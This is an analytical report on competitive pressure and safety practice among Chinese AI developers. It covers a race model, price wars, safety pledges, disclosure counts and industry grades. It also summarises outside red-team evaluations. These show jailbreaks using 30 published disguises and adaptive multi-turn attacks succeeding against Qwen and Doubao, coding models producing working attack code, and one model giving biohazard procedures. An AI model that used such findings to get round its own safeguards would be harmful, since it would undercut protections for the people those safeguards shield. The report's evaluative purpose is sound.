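*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why competing developers might neglect safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first and wins. The winner's system then works with probability equal to its own *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

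Suppose one team has a capability of 0.6 and its rival has 0.5. If the rival takes no precautions, its score is 0.5. The stronger team wins only if 0.6 − *s* is greater than 0.5, so it has to keep its safety level, *s*, below 0.1, the size of its lead. It can win the race, but with at least a 90% chance of disaster.

The rival's willingness to forgo all precautions depends on how much it minds losing. Armstrong and his co-authors give a team 1 point for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can keep its safety level as high as its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

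With *e* = 0.5, the leader in this example can choose *s* = 0.2, which gives it a score of 0.4. To beat that, the rival would have to keep its own safety below 0.1, so it would expect less than 0.1 points from winning. If it lets the leader win, it has a 20% chance of getting half a point, or an expected 0.1 points, so it gains nothing by cutting its precautions further. Less hostility has doubled the leader's safety, but the chance of disaster is still 80%.

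Enmity is probably lower between some Chinese companies than their advertising suggests, since Alibaba, for example, owns part of Moonshot.

The paper's least expected result is that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. With five teams, the two figures are 80% and 83%. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Still, Chinese developers publicly compare their scores at almost every launch, which puts them closer to the case with full information. By this logic, Alibaba's preview without scores was slightly good for safety, provided that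 its rivals did not assume the model was highly capable.

The price cuts of May 2024 were rather like the race in the paper, where each team gives up a little more in response to the others. The lowest price fell from 1 yuan to 0.8, then to 0.5, then to zero. Outsiders can follow these cuts because prices are public, but they cannot track safety the same way because companies seldom say how long they tested a model.

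The model also fits these companies poorly because Armstrong and his co-authors assume a single race in which the first team to finish takes everything. Tencent releases a major version every two months. Two more weeks of testing would delay it by about a quarter of one cycle, and it could still win the next. But a company that wants to keep up that pace has at most two months for each round of testing, even if the language model needs more.

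Several companies also survive each round. Baidu lost its early lead in chatbots and is still selling models. Companies therefore have less to fear from losing than they do in the paper, and less reason to take risks. But the losers' precautions also matter, because a badly tested model from the company in fourth place can still do harm, especially if its weights are open.

Registration adds a minimum level of safety spending that the paper does not include. Suppose the law required both teams in the example to spend at least 0.05 on safety. The rival's best score would drop to 0.45, and the leader could spend almost 0.15, which is the shared minimum plus its lead of 0.10, and still win. In China this works for content security, but the minimum for cyberattacks and biological weapons is close to zero.

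The paper's model may be too optimistic in assuming that a team that causes a disaster loses everything. A company whose language model helps someone attack a hospital loses some money and reputation, but the patients bear most of the harm. Self-interest would therefore lead the company to take fewer precautions than a team in the paper.

### Official warnings about competition

Chinese officials have warned against excessive AI competition several times, though not always against competition between companies. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked AI competition between countries was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. He compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that officials had rarely used "gray rhino"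 for a specific risk, and that its earlier uses in finance had tended to accompany government action.

On 29 August 2025 Zhang Kailin, an official at the state planning agency, promised to avoid "disorderly competition" and a "follow-the-crowd" approach to AI. He wanted provinces to build on their own strengths instead of duplicating one another's projects. Fortune (2025) connected the remarks to the government's fear of overcapacity like that in electric cars. Excess data centres are an economic problem, and closing some of them would not give Alibaba or Tencent more time to test a model.

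On February 13, 2026, during the New Year giveaways, the market regulator summoned Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance's Douyin and three other platforms. It told them to obey the laws on pricing and unfair competition and to stop cutthroat promotions, as Cheng (2026) reported in *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition*. The announcement did not mention AI. The law firm CMS says only that the meeting "may have been related" to the AI red envelopes, in its *China regulatory update*. The date and the companies summoned make that likely, but several of them were also competing in food delivery.

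*Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (Bao, 2026) reports that new compliance rules on below-cost prices and exclusive deals accompanied the talks. ByteDance still handed out its prizes at the gala three days later, and on 17 February Qwen announced that it would extend its promotions. In March regulators summoned 12 platforms, but the complaints described in Caixin Global's *Beijing Summons Tech Giants to Curb Cutthroat Competition* (2026) concern matters such as Taobao's delivery service adding merchants to promotions without their agreement.

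Two months after that meeting, a new round of AI price cuts began. Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo V2.5 model by 99% in late May, and DeepSeek cut its prices at about the same time. In June, Tencent cut the price of its Hy-MT2-Pro model by nearly 70%, and ByteDance introduced a video model at half the price of the standard version. Alibaba offered its newest model, Qwen3.7-Max, at half price during the annual 18 June shopping festival, so the shopping calendar again explains part of the timing of its cut. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) quotes Bank of America analysts who saw only small differences in ability between the leading models. Zhang Junlin had given the same reason for the price war two years earlier.

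Shu Wei, a vice minister at the market regulator, announced the most concrete plans on 20 September 2026. He said the regulator would investigate the costs of companies that disrupt markets with malicious low prices, speed up a revision of the Price Law, and draft rules against selling at unreasonably low prices, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026). "Involution" is the Chinese term for exhausting competition that improves nothing. Shu was speaking about companies in general. Eight weeks later, Tencent was offering Hy4 flash for free inside WorkBuddy.

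Such rules would be difficult to apply to language models. The cost of a token depends on how busy the servers are and how the company spreads its training costs, so a price that looks absurdly low may still be profitable. If regulators raised prices, the companies would have more money for safety testing, but they could spend it on chips instead.

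## Safety pledges and what the companies have published

In December 2024, seven months after the first price war, 17 Chinese AI companies promised to test their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models could do. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, a ByteDance subsidiary and DeepSeek were among them. A joint promise could ease competitive pressure, since a company that spends a month on testing loses less if its rivals do the same. But this works only if each company can see that the others are keeping the promise, and so far they have published very few test results.

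### What the companies promised

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that tests AI models, announced the pledge under the name Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the work, according to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. The signatories promised to:

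- set up teams or other internal structures responsible for the safety of their models;
- test models before release, including by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do;
- protect their data and critical infrastructure;
- be open with the government and the public about the abilities, limits and risks of their models;
- take suitable safety measures when they release open-source models;
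- support research into the risks of large models, and use the models to help solve global problems.

Most of these promises are hard for an outsider to check. The promised safety team could be any size. The testing clause lets the company choose the tests, whereas the registration standard fixes the number of questions and the pass mark. In the clause on open-source models, "suitable" measures could mean anything from filtering the training data to adding a warning to the download page. Transparency is the easiest promise to check, because the public can see what a company has disclosed.

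The pledge is voluntary, though Singer thinks the ministry's backing gives it more weight than a private promise would have. He cites a precedent from 2019 and 2020, when working groups from the same alliance drew up recommendations and a joint pledge that became a foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 may therefore have been preparing for a law it expected. No such law on frontier risk has followed yet, although the industry added commitments on agents in February 2026.

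### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese pledge, because the two are very similar and in places match word for word. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* likewise describes Chinese developers as starting to adapt governance measures pioneered abroad.

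The main difference is that the Seoul commitments are built around red lines. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, to explain how it would keep its models below that level, and to hold a model back if it could not. It also promised to publish this plan, usually called a safety framework, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that could break into a hospital's network on its own unless effective safeguards were in place. Without those safeguards, it would have to hold the model back even if a rival was about to launch a similar one.

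The Chinese pledge has no such red lines, although it goes further on data security and open-source models. Singer suggests that China wants AI to help its economy, and that red lines could look too restrictive to a government still worried about the effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Companies may also have avoided red lines because of competition, since a company that promised to withhold a model could lose the market, a much greater risk than paying the salaries of a safety team.

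American companies' retreat from their promises supports this second explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's graded comparison of AI developers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a red line. Some of them made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Companies that adopt red lines can therefore still back away from them, and Alibaba or Tencent might have done the same with theirs.

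Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit, so the agreement never required the platform companies to publish a safety framework. According to Singer, the organisers approached Chinese companies beforehand, and he does not think lack of interest was the only reason they did not sign. The Future of Life Institute found that in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, Z.ai had still not published the framework it promised. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published one either.

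### How many releases came with safety results

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, has produced the broadest measure of what Chinese developers disclose, a count covering 857 models. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* lists the developers as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and five start-ups: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Huawei, Xiaomi and Meituan are not in the sample. The count covers releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026, so it ends before the release of Tencent's Hy4.

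According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers recorded when each model appeared and whether its weights were open, and searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. They counted a result only if it was a number or a substantive finding about a named model. It could concern harmful or toxic answers, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities, or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training).

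General statements did not count. DeepSeek, for example, has said in a published document that it evaluates the safety of its models, attacks them in tests and is developing internal systems for managing risk. The document does not show how any particular DeepSeek model performed.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A specific safety result | 31 | 3.6% |
| A result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
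| A result published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The figure of 16 late results comes from SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian summary of the count. That leaves six of the 31 releases with no stated timing, perhaps because the researchers could not date the results. Another 13 releases presumably came with a vaguer statement about safety, since they were counted neither as giving a specific result nor as disclosing nothing.

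The 3.6% figure depends a good deal on what counts as a release. SemiAnalysis did not count a result for one model as covering its other sizes and versions. If Alibaba released a model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest, the count would show one release with a result and seven without. This makes a company with many small models look worse than one with a single flagship. That is partly fair, because a small version may refuse dangerous requests less reliably than the large one and is the version most people can run at home. But SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages, because the companies name and divide their models differently.

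Research models account for little of the gap. The sample contains 741 models meant for products and 116 meant for research. Even if all 31 results belonged to product models, the share would rise only to 4.2%.

The 3.6% figure comes from a sample that begins more than three years before the companies made their pledge, so it doesn't measure how well they kept it. A better guide is the share for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Chinese developers began releasing these in late 2024, so nearly all of them date from after the pledge or the few weeks before it. SecurityLab reports that 93% of these newer and more capable models had no published safety results. The remaining 7% is about twice the overall share, which may mean that disclosure has improved a little.

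#### Late results

The late results took a median of 42 days to appear, and the slowest took 349 days. On Tencent's two-month release schedule, a result published after 42 days would reach customers two thirds of the way through the model's time as the newest version, when the company would already be preparing the next one. The delay matters more for open weights, because someone who downloads a model in its first week may still be running it when a bad result appears six weeks later.

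A company that publishes its safety results late may still have finished testing before the launch and then spent six weeks writing up the work. When competition is close, the report is easy to postpone because customers can use the model without it, as they could with Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0.

#### What the results covered

Of the nine releases with results at launch, only four had results on behavioural safety, meaning how the model responds to harmful requests and similar situations, and three had tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological harm. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. GLM-5.3, from the start-up Z.ai, came closest, according to SecurityLab.

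SemiAnalysis did not count American releases in the same way, so its figures can't be used to measure how far Chinese companies are behind American ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports with some of their major models, but they also release smaller models and updates. Counting all of those would probably give them a much lower share of releases with safety reports than counting only their flagships.

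### Alibaba's grades

The Future of Life Institute compares Chinese and American developers by the same criteria. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies, of which Alibaba Cloud is the only Chinese platform company. The index has no grades for Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance or Huawei.

The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas until 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and does not publish the individual ones. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Including Zeng partly addresses the Chinese regulator's complaint about misleading foreign test reports.

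| Area (number of indicators) | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms (9) | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks (4) | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety (4) | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability (4) | D- | F | F | B |
| Information sharing (10) | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- (0.87) | D- (0.88) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |

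The table includes Anthropic because it had the highest overall grade. The scores in brackets use the American scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The 0.01 gap between Alibaba and Z.ai is too small to be meaningful. If one of the seven experts had graded Alibaba one step (about 0.3 points) higher throughout, its average would have risen by roughly 0.04, putting it ahead of Z.ai.

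Alibaba received an F for risk assessment, which covers the kind of testing that the December 2024 pledge was about. The indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard testers tried to bring those capabilities out, trials of whether people can do more harm with the model's help, and testing by outsiders before release. The F means the experts saw almost nothing that deserved credit, but they could not see unpublished tests.

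The institute also surveyed the companies on matters such as outside testing, internal use of unreleased models and whistleblower protection. Alibaba did not return the survey, though it could have used it to describe tests it had not written up elsewhere. Z.ai returned it and still got an F for risk assessment, so answering would not necessarily have helped Alibaba much.

Alibaba's best grade was a C- for current harms, compared with Meta's D-. Much of the evidence in this area did not depend on Alibaba's own documents, and it included four sets of benchmarks, which are standard tests of how safely a model behaves. In its summary, the institute describes Alibaba's results as stronger than expected. Alibaba's models therefore behave better than its published documents would suggest, which is what one would expect if the company does more safety work than it publishes. But the benchmarks mostly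 test how a model responds to harmful requests, so they are weaker evidence of whether Alibaba measured how much its models could help a skilled attacker.

The experts also credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about misalignment, the tendency of a model to pursue aims its developer did not intend. They mainly criticized the company for having no safety framework and leaving the most serious risks to the government, an approach they called "complete passivity". They wrote that Alibaba's rating mostly reflected China's regulatory environment, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek works under the same rules and did worse in four of the six areas.

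In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers praised practices that Chinese law requires, including labeling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. They thought these rules gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators. The overall grades do not divide neatly by country. In the 2026 edition, the French company Mistral came last, and the American company xAI also failed.

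The grades are a poor guide to the companies' latest models because the evidence ends five months before the November 2026 releases. Alibaba's new protections for Qwen4-Max might have improved its grades if it had documented them well.

### Safety work inside Alibaba and ByteDance

According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba divides its safety work between the team that builds the Qwen models and the group's security team. The Qwen team can change how a model behaves through training, and the security team can presumably protect the services that run on it, for example by screening what users type. This has the advantage that people who do not have to launch the model also look at its risks. But without a published framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the security team could delay a launch that the Qwen team and the sales staff wanted.

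Outsiders can examine Qwen3Guard more closely than any other part of this work. It is a family of safety classifiers that Alibaba released with open weights in September 2025. Qwen3Guard classifies a user's request or a model's answer as safe, unsafe or controversial. Each customer can decide how strictly to treat controversial content, so a school could block answers that a publisher would allow. One version checks complete texts. Another checks an answer token by token as the main model generates it, and can stop the model partway through dangerous instructions.

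Qwen3Guard covers both Chinese meanings of safety. Its categories include violence, illegal acts such as hacking, self-harm, personal information, jailbreaks and politically sensitive topics. Anyone can test the classifier on their own examples, which makes it better evidence than a general promise to screen harmful content. It also helps smaller companies that could not afford to build their own. But a classifier is a safeguard and doesn't measure what the model behind it can do, as a safety evaluation would. A person who downloads an open Qwen model to misuse it can also run it without Qwen3Guard.

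ByteDance set up a department for AI data and safety in August 2026, but the department's reported work is largely about data quality. Data quality and safety work overlap, because the people who remove duplicate or badly written pages from the training data can also remove instructions for making weapons. But cleaner data also makes a model more useful, so ByteDance would have good reason to fund this work even if it cared only about catching up with its rivals. The department would be stronger evidence that ByteDance had changed its safety practice if the company published tests showing what its models could no longer do.

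Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, concludes that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with the rules rather than a research priority. Several of its sources argued that American limits on chips could make safety worse. This argument has some merit because safety tests also need computing power, and a company short of chips has to choose between testing its current model and training the next one. But the limits do not explain why a company would not disclose tests it had already run.

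### Results that only the regulator sees

Chinese companies can reasonably reply to all of these figures that they test their models for the regulator and file the results privately. SemiAnalysis accepts that this is possible. Baptista also notes in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that the count measures public disclosure, not whether the companies tested their models.

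A company's silence about safety testing is stronger evidence that it hasn't tested when companies that do test usually publish their results. Suppose half of all developers test whether their models can help with cyberattacks. If those that test publish 80% of the time, only 17% of the silent developers have tested. If they publish 5% of the time, 49% of the silent developers have tested, which is almost the same as the share among all developers. Chinese developers seldom publish, so silence from Baidu or ByteDance is weak evidence either way. Silence about a new OpenAI flagship model would be more worrying, because OpenAI normally publishes a safety report.

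Companies file privately because registration requires it. Unlike publication, filing lets officials check a company's claims on the model itself and refuse to approve the service. CAICT also tests Chinese models, but it has left the names out of most of its results, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out.

The files that companies must submit for registration are mainly about content. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* shows that some of the requirements apply only to the standard's first one or two groups of risks, and that the strictest tests concern politically sensitive material. So even complete and honest files may include no tests for frontier risk. Companies may run such tests voluntarily, but the fact that they submitted files is not evidence that they do.

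Private filing does not solve the problem of competition either. Alibaba can assume that Tencent has done the tests required for registration, but it has to take Tencent's word on tests covered only by the voluntary pledge. A manager who wants to launch next week can argue that rivals are probably skipping those tests.

The first company to publish could also put itself at a disadvantage. If it reported honestly that its model had helped testers plan an attack in 8% of attempts, journalists would report the figure and competitors would use it in their sales pitches, while a company with a worse model and no report would escape attention. Requiring all the companies to publish would remove this disadvantage. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argues for binding Chinese rules at least as strong as SB 53, a California law that requires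 large developers to publish safety frameworks. It argues that such rules would also make China's appeals for international cooperation on safety more believable.

Compliance Week, a trade publication for corporate compliance staff, expects China to add a short list of requirements to its existing pre-release checks. These could include tests for help with cyberattacks or pathogens. The government has a reason to avoid slowing companies down, because it plans for new smart devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

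Users outside China have the least access to unpublished safety-test results. A hospital in Jakarta or São Paulo can download an open Qwen or Hunyuan model and connect it to its own records without dealing with the Chinese regulator. If the developer has published no results, the hospital has to test the model itself or find someone else who has.

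## What outside tests of the models found

Four groups have done some of this testing: CAICT, Concordia AI, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and a team mostly from Fudan University in Shanghai. All four are based in China, so officials cannot easily dismiss their results as foreign attempts to discredit Chinese models. The groups have tested Alibaba's models more than those of the other platform companies, and their results give quite different impressions of how safe those models are.

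### CAICT's test of coding models

CAICT tested 15 open-weight coding models in July 2025. Nine came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI. CAICT gave the models three kinds of tasks: writing code from a description, rewriting existing code, and explaining code. It looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. Then it gave each model an overall risk rating.

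| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Only four models received one of the two better ratings, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high risk. It is hard to say more about Alibaba because CAICT anonymised most of the results.

The most serious findings came from having the models write code from a description. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. About 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced tricks and resisted malicious rewriting tasks 53.7% of the time. They also made errors when explaining code, but that task left less room for misuse.

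A model that can write working attack code cannot necessarily carry out a successful attack. Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners tested seven leading models at about the same time in PACEbench, a set of more realistic hacking exercises with several computers and real defences. The models completed some simple tasks, but none got past defences such as a web application firewall, which filters the traffic reaching a website. CAICT's results are therefore better evidence of weak refusals than of dangerous ability. They are also out of date, since coding models from mid-2025 are much weaker than those from late 2026.

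CAICT's tests are also limited because companies choose whether to take part, so a company with a poor model can stay away. For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register, planned to test their models in June and July, and promised certificates and published results. The new round also covers agents and AI features on smartphones.

Leaving the models unnamed makes the test results less useful. CAICT found, for example, that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to induce it to. A bank choosing between Chinese models would want to know which model this was.

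### A comparison with American models

In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) named every model they tested. They compared ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which handles text and pictures, with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. They also compared ByteDance's image generator, Seedream 4.5, with Google's Nano Banana Pro.

| Test (higher is safer, maximum 100) | Qwen3-VL | Doubao 1.8 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
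|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, standard benchmarks | 80.2 | 82.1 | 91.6 | 88.1 |
| Text, disguised requests: safe answers | 33.4 | 31.4 | 54.3 | 41.2 |
| Text, disguised requests: resisted every disguise | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Recognising unsafe text in 18 languages | 64 | 52 | 78 | 67 |
| Following American, European and Singaporean rules | 77.1 | 64.6 | 90.2 | 73.5 |
| Pictures with text, standard benchmarks | 83.3 | 72.0 | 92.1 | 82.5 |
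| Pictures with text, disguised requests | 78.9 | 58.7 | 97.2 | 75.4 |

GPT-5.2 came first in every row of the table. The table leaves out xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which did worse than both Chinese models on the standard text benchmarks and on following rules.

#### Standard benchmarks

The text score averages five benchmarks. Four of them contain harmful or provocative requests, and a model earns points by refusing or answering harmlessly. Qwen3-VL tied with GPT-5.2 for first place on two of these. Doubao had the best score on a third and tied with GPT-5.2 on Flames, a difficult benchmark in Chinese.

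The fifth benchmark, BBQ, lowers Qwen3-VL's average. It tests social bias with multiple-choice questions, and Qwen3-VL answered 45 of 100 correctly, against 98 for GPT-5.2. In one example, which presented a conversation between a teenager and an older person, Qwen3-VL answered that the older person was out of touch, although nothing in the conversation supported this.

That result is probably too harsh. BBQ has about 58,000 questions, and to save money Ma and colleagues first removed those that an open Qwen model could answer easily. If Qwen3-VL shares that model's weaknesses, the remaining questions were harder for it than for its rivals. Without BBQ, Qwen3-VL would average 89.0, moving it from fourth place to second, a point behind GPT-5.2. Doubao would average 84.9.

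The samples are also small. With 100 questions, a score of 79 has a margin of error of about eight points. The stated sample for StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, is 331, but all five models' scores are multiples of one sixtieth, so the real sample was probably 60.

#### Disguised requests

For the hardest text test, Ma and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and disguised each one in 30 ways that other researchers had already published. Qwen3-VL and Doubao 1.8 each failed against at least one disguise for every request, while GPT-5.2 resisted all 30 disguises for six of the requests.

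These scores make the models look less safe than they are, because a model must resist all 30 disguises of a request to pass. If a model gave way to each disguise 10% of the time, and each attempt were independent, it would resist all 30 for only about 4% of requests (0.9³⁰). The share of safe answers is more informative because it counts every attempt. By that measure, both Chinese models gave harmful answers about two thirds of the time, and GPT-5.2 a little under half. The two-point gap between Qwen3-VL and Doubao is too small to matter.

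Long conversations in which the attacker adapted to the model's replies usually worked better than fixed wording, such as a standard role-play script. A company that tests only with a fixed list of questions, as the registration rule allows, would probably miss a model's vulnerability to adaptive attacks.

There are reasons to doubt the exact figures. Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's own safety classifier, judged whether answers were safe. It labelled 80.8% of GPT-5.2's answers as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so it must have classified at least 26% as both refusals and unsafe. A model can refuse and then give the harmful content anyway, but this seems unlikely to happen often enough to explain all of those cases. The classifier may have been too strict, though it was strict with Alibaba's rivals as well. The project web page for *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, by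 Ma, Wang and colleagues, also gives worst-case scores of 82% for GPT-5.2 and 12% for Doubao, which are very different from those in the report, though the two models rank in the same order in both.

#### Languages and laws

In the language test, the models acted as moderators, judging whether someone else's text was unsafe. Their F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe and *R* is the share of unsafe texts that the model flags. A model that flags half of the unsafe texts and no safe ones scores 0.67.

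Qwen3-VL was the best of the five models at recognising unsafe answers in a standard set of texts in 17 languages, scoring 0.79. On a second set, based on the rules of different countries, it scored 0.53 for recognising unsafe prompts, compared with 0.33 for Doubao and 0.84 for GPT-5.2. Both Chinese models did best on these prompts in Chinese, scoring 0.64 and 0.45, but GPT-5.2 scored higher in Chinese too. A model that moderates poorly does not necessarily give harmful answers itself, so this test matters mainly to companies that want to use a model to screen content.

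Ma and colleagues also turned three sets of rules into test questions: a voluntary American standard for managing AI risk, the European Union's AI Act, and Singapore's principles for AI in finance. Qwen3-VL came second overall. Doubao did worst on the European rules, with 55.6%. In one of the finance questions, a user wanted fewer people to abandon their applications on a lending platform, and Doubao suggested making the disclosures less prominent. ByteDance sells its models to businesses, so that failure could affect borrowers who never use Doubao.

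#### Pictures

Qwen3-VL came second on both tests that combined pictures with text. Doubao came last when the testers disguised their requests. Its most worrying failure was giving procedural instructions for a biological hazard in reply to an undisguised request with a picture. One example does not show how often this happens, but it concerns a frontier risk that the registration test mostly leaves out.

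Seedream's results need careful reading. Its headline score for disguised requests is 19.7% safe, against 54% for Google's Nano Banana Pro. But this score counts only harmless images, so a model that correctly refuses a request gets no credit. The number of harmful images is a fairer comparison. Under the stronger of two methods of attack, with 100 requests in each category, the results were:

| Category | Seedream 4.5: harmful | Seedream 4.5: refused | Nano Banana Pro: harmful | Nano Banana Pro: refused |
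|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 12 | 58 | 25 | 2 |
| Violence and gore | 19 | 57 | 25 | 10 |
| Hate | 84 | 11 | 33 | 43 |

ByteDance's model produced fewer harmful images than Google's in two of the three categories. It failed badly on hate, often drawing racist images and historical hate symbols.

The team also tested both image generators against China's Interim Measures, using a private set of requests on subjects such as subversion, terrorism, discrimination and privacy. ByteDance's Seedream produced prohibited images for 32.5% of requests and Google's Nano Banana Pro for 28%. Seedream did worse than Google's model on political subversion and misinformation, which is surprising because Chinese companies' public services must pass a test on these subjects. ByteDance may rely on filters in its apps to block prohibited images that the model generates. Qwen3-VL, another Alibaba model, judged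 the images, and people reviewed the borderline cases.

### Alibaba's best and worst results

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL gave far fewer safe answers when requests were disguised. When Ma and colleagues asked it the forbidden questions in StrongREJECT directly, it answered safely 96.7% of the time, the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They also tested each model on roughly 3,000 disguised versions of 100 requests, some of which came from StrongREJECT. Qwen3-VL answered safely 33.4% of the time on this test, compared with 54.3% for GPT-5.2.

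Two models that looked equally safe in one test were 21 percentage points apart in the other. Both could recognise a harmful request in plain words, but Alibaba's was worse at recognising the same sort of request in an altered form. Ma and colleagues call Qwen3-VL a "Polarized Rule-Follower", meaning that it obeys explicit rules but struggles to work out the intention behind a request.

Another of Alibaba's models did well with direct questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports that the open model Qwen3 235B averaged 0.79 out of 1 on a Stanford benchmark, higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.74), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (0.71) and DeepSeek's R1 (0.48). Qwen3 scored 0.88 on legal risks and risks to people's rights, but 0.61 on system and operational risks, where GPT-5 scored 0.98.

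Chinese regulation can explain only part of Alibaba's pattern. Alibaba's strengths resemble what the regulation requires. A company preparing for the registration test would train its models to recognise forbidden subjects, but have less reason to train them against an attacker who keeps trying. But ByteDance prepares for the same regulator, and Doubao gave safe answers to only 75% of the direct questions in StrongREJECT.

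### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers around the world in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. In each area, a model gets a capability score, from tests of what it can do, and a safety score, from tests such as whether it refuses harmful requests or answers honestly. The platform combines the two scores into a risk index that rises with higher capability and lower safety, because a model that is poor at refusing harmful requests is more dangerous if it also knows a great deal.

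Such an index can rise even when safeguards improve. In a simplified formula, which is an illustration and not Concordia AI's own, risk equals *c*(1 − *s*), where *c* is capability and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A model with a capability of 0.4 and a safety score of 0.5 has a risk of 0.20. If its successor scores 0.8 for capability and 0.7 for safety, the risk rises to 0.24, even though the new model refuses more often. Its developer would have had to raise safety to 0.75 to keep the risk at 0.20.

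The platform's first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Its summary, *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, reports that the highest risk index rose over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

The indices for Alibaba's Qwen models rose early and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical areas. Better safeguards are the most likely reason for the fall, since new models are usually more capable than earlier ones. The biology index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four areas, although they were among the most capable models in the world.

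Many developers had weak safeguards. On one biological benchmark, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. Only the GPT and Claude families, and not Qwen or Hunyuan, consistently scored above 80 on a test that used 31 methods of getting around a model's training. Models that reason step by step were much more capable than others but about equally safe, which makes them riskier by the index's logic.

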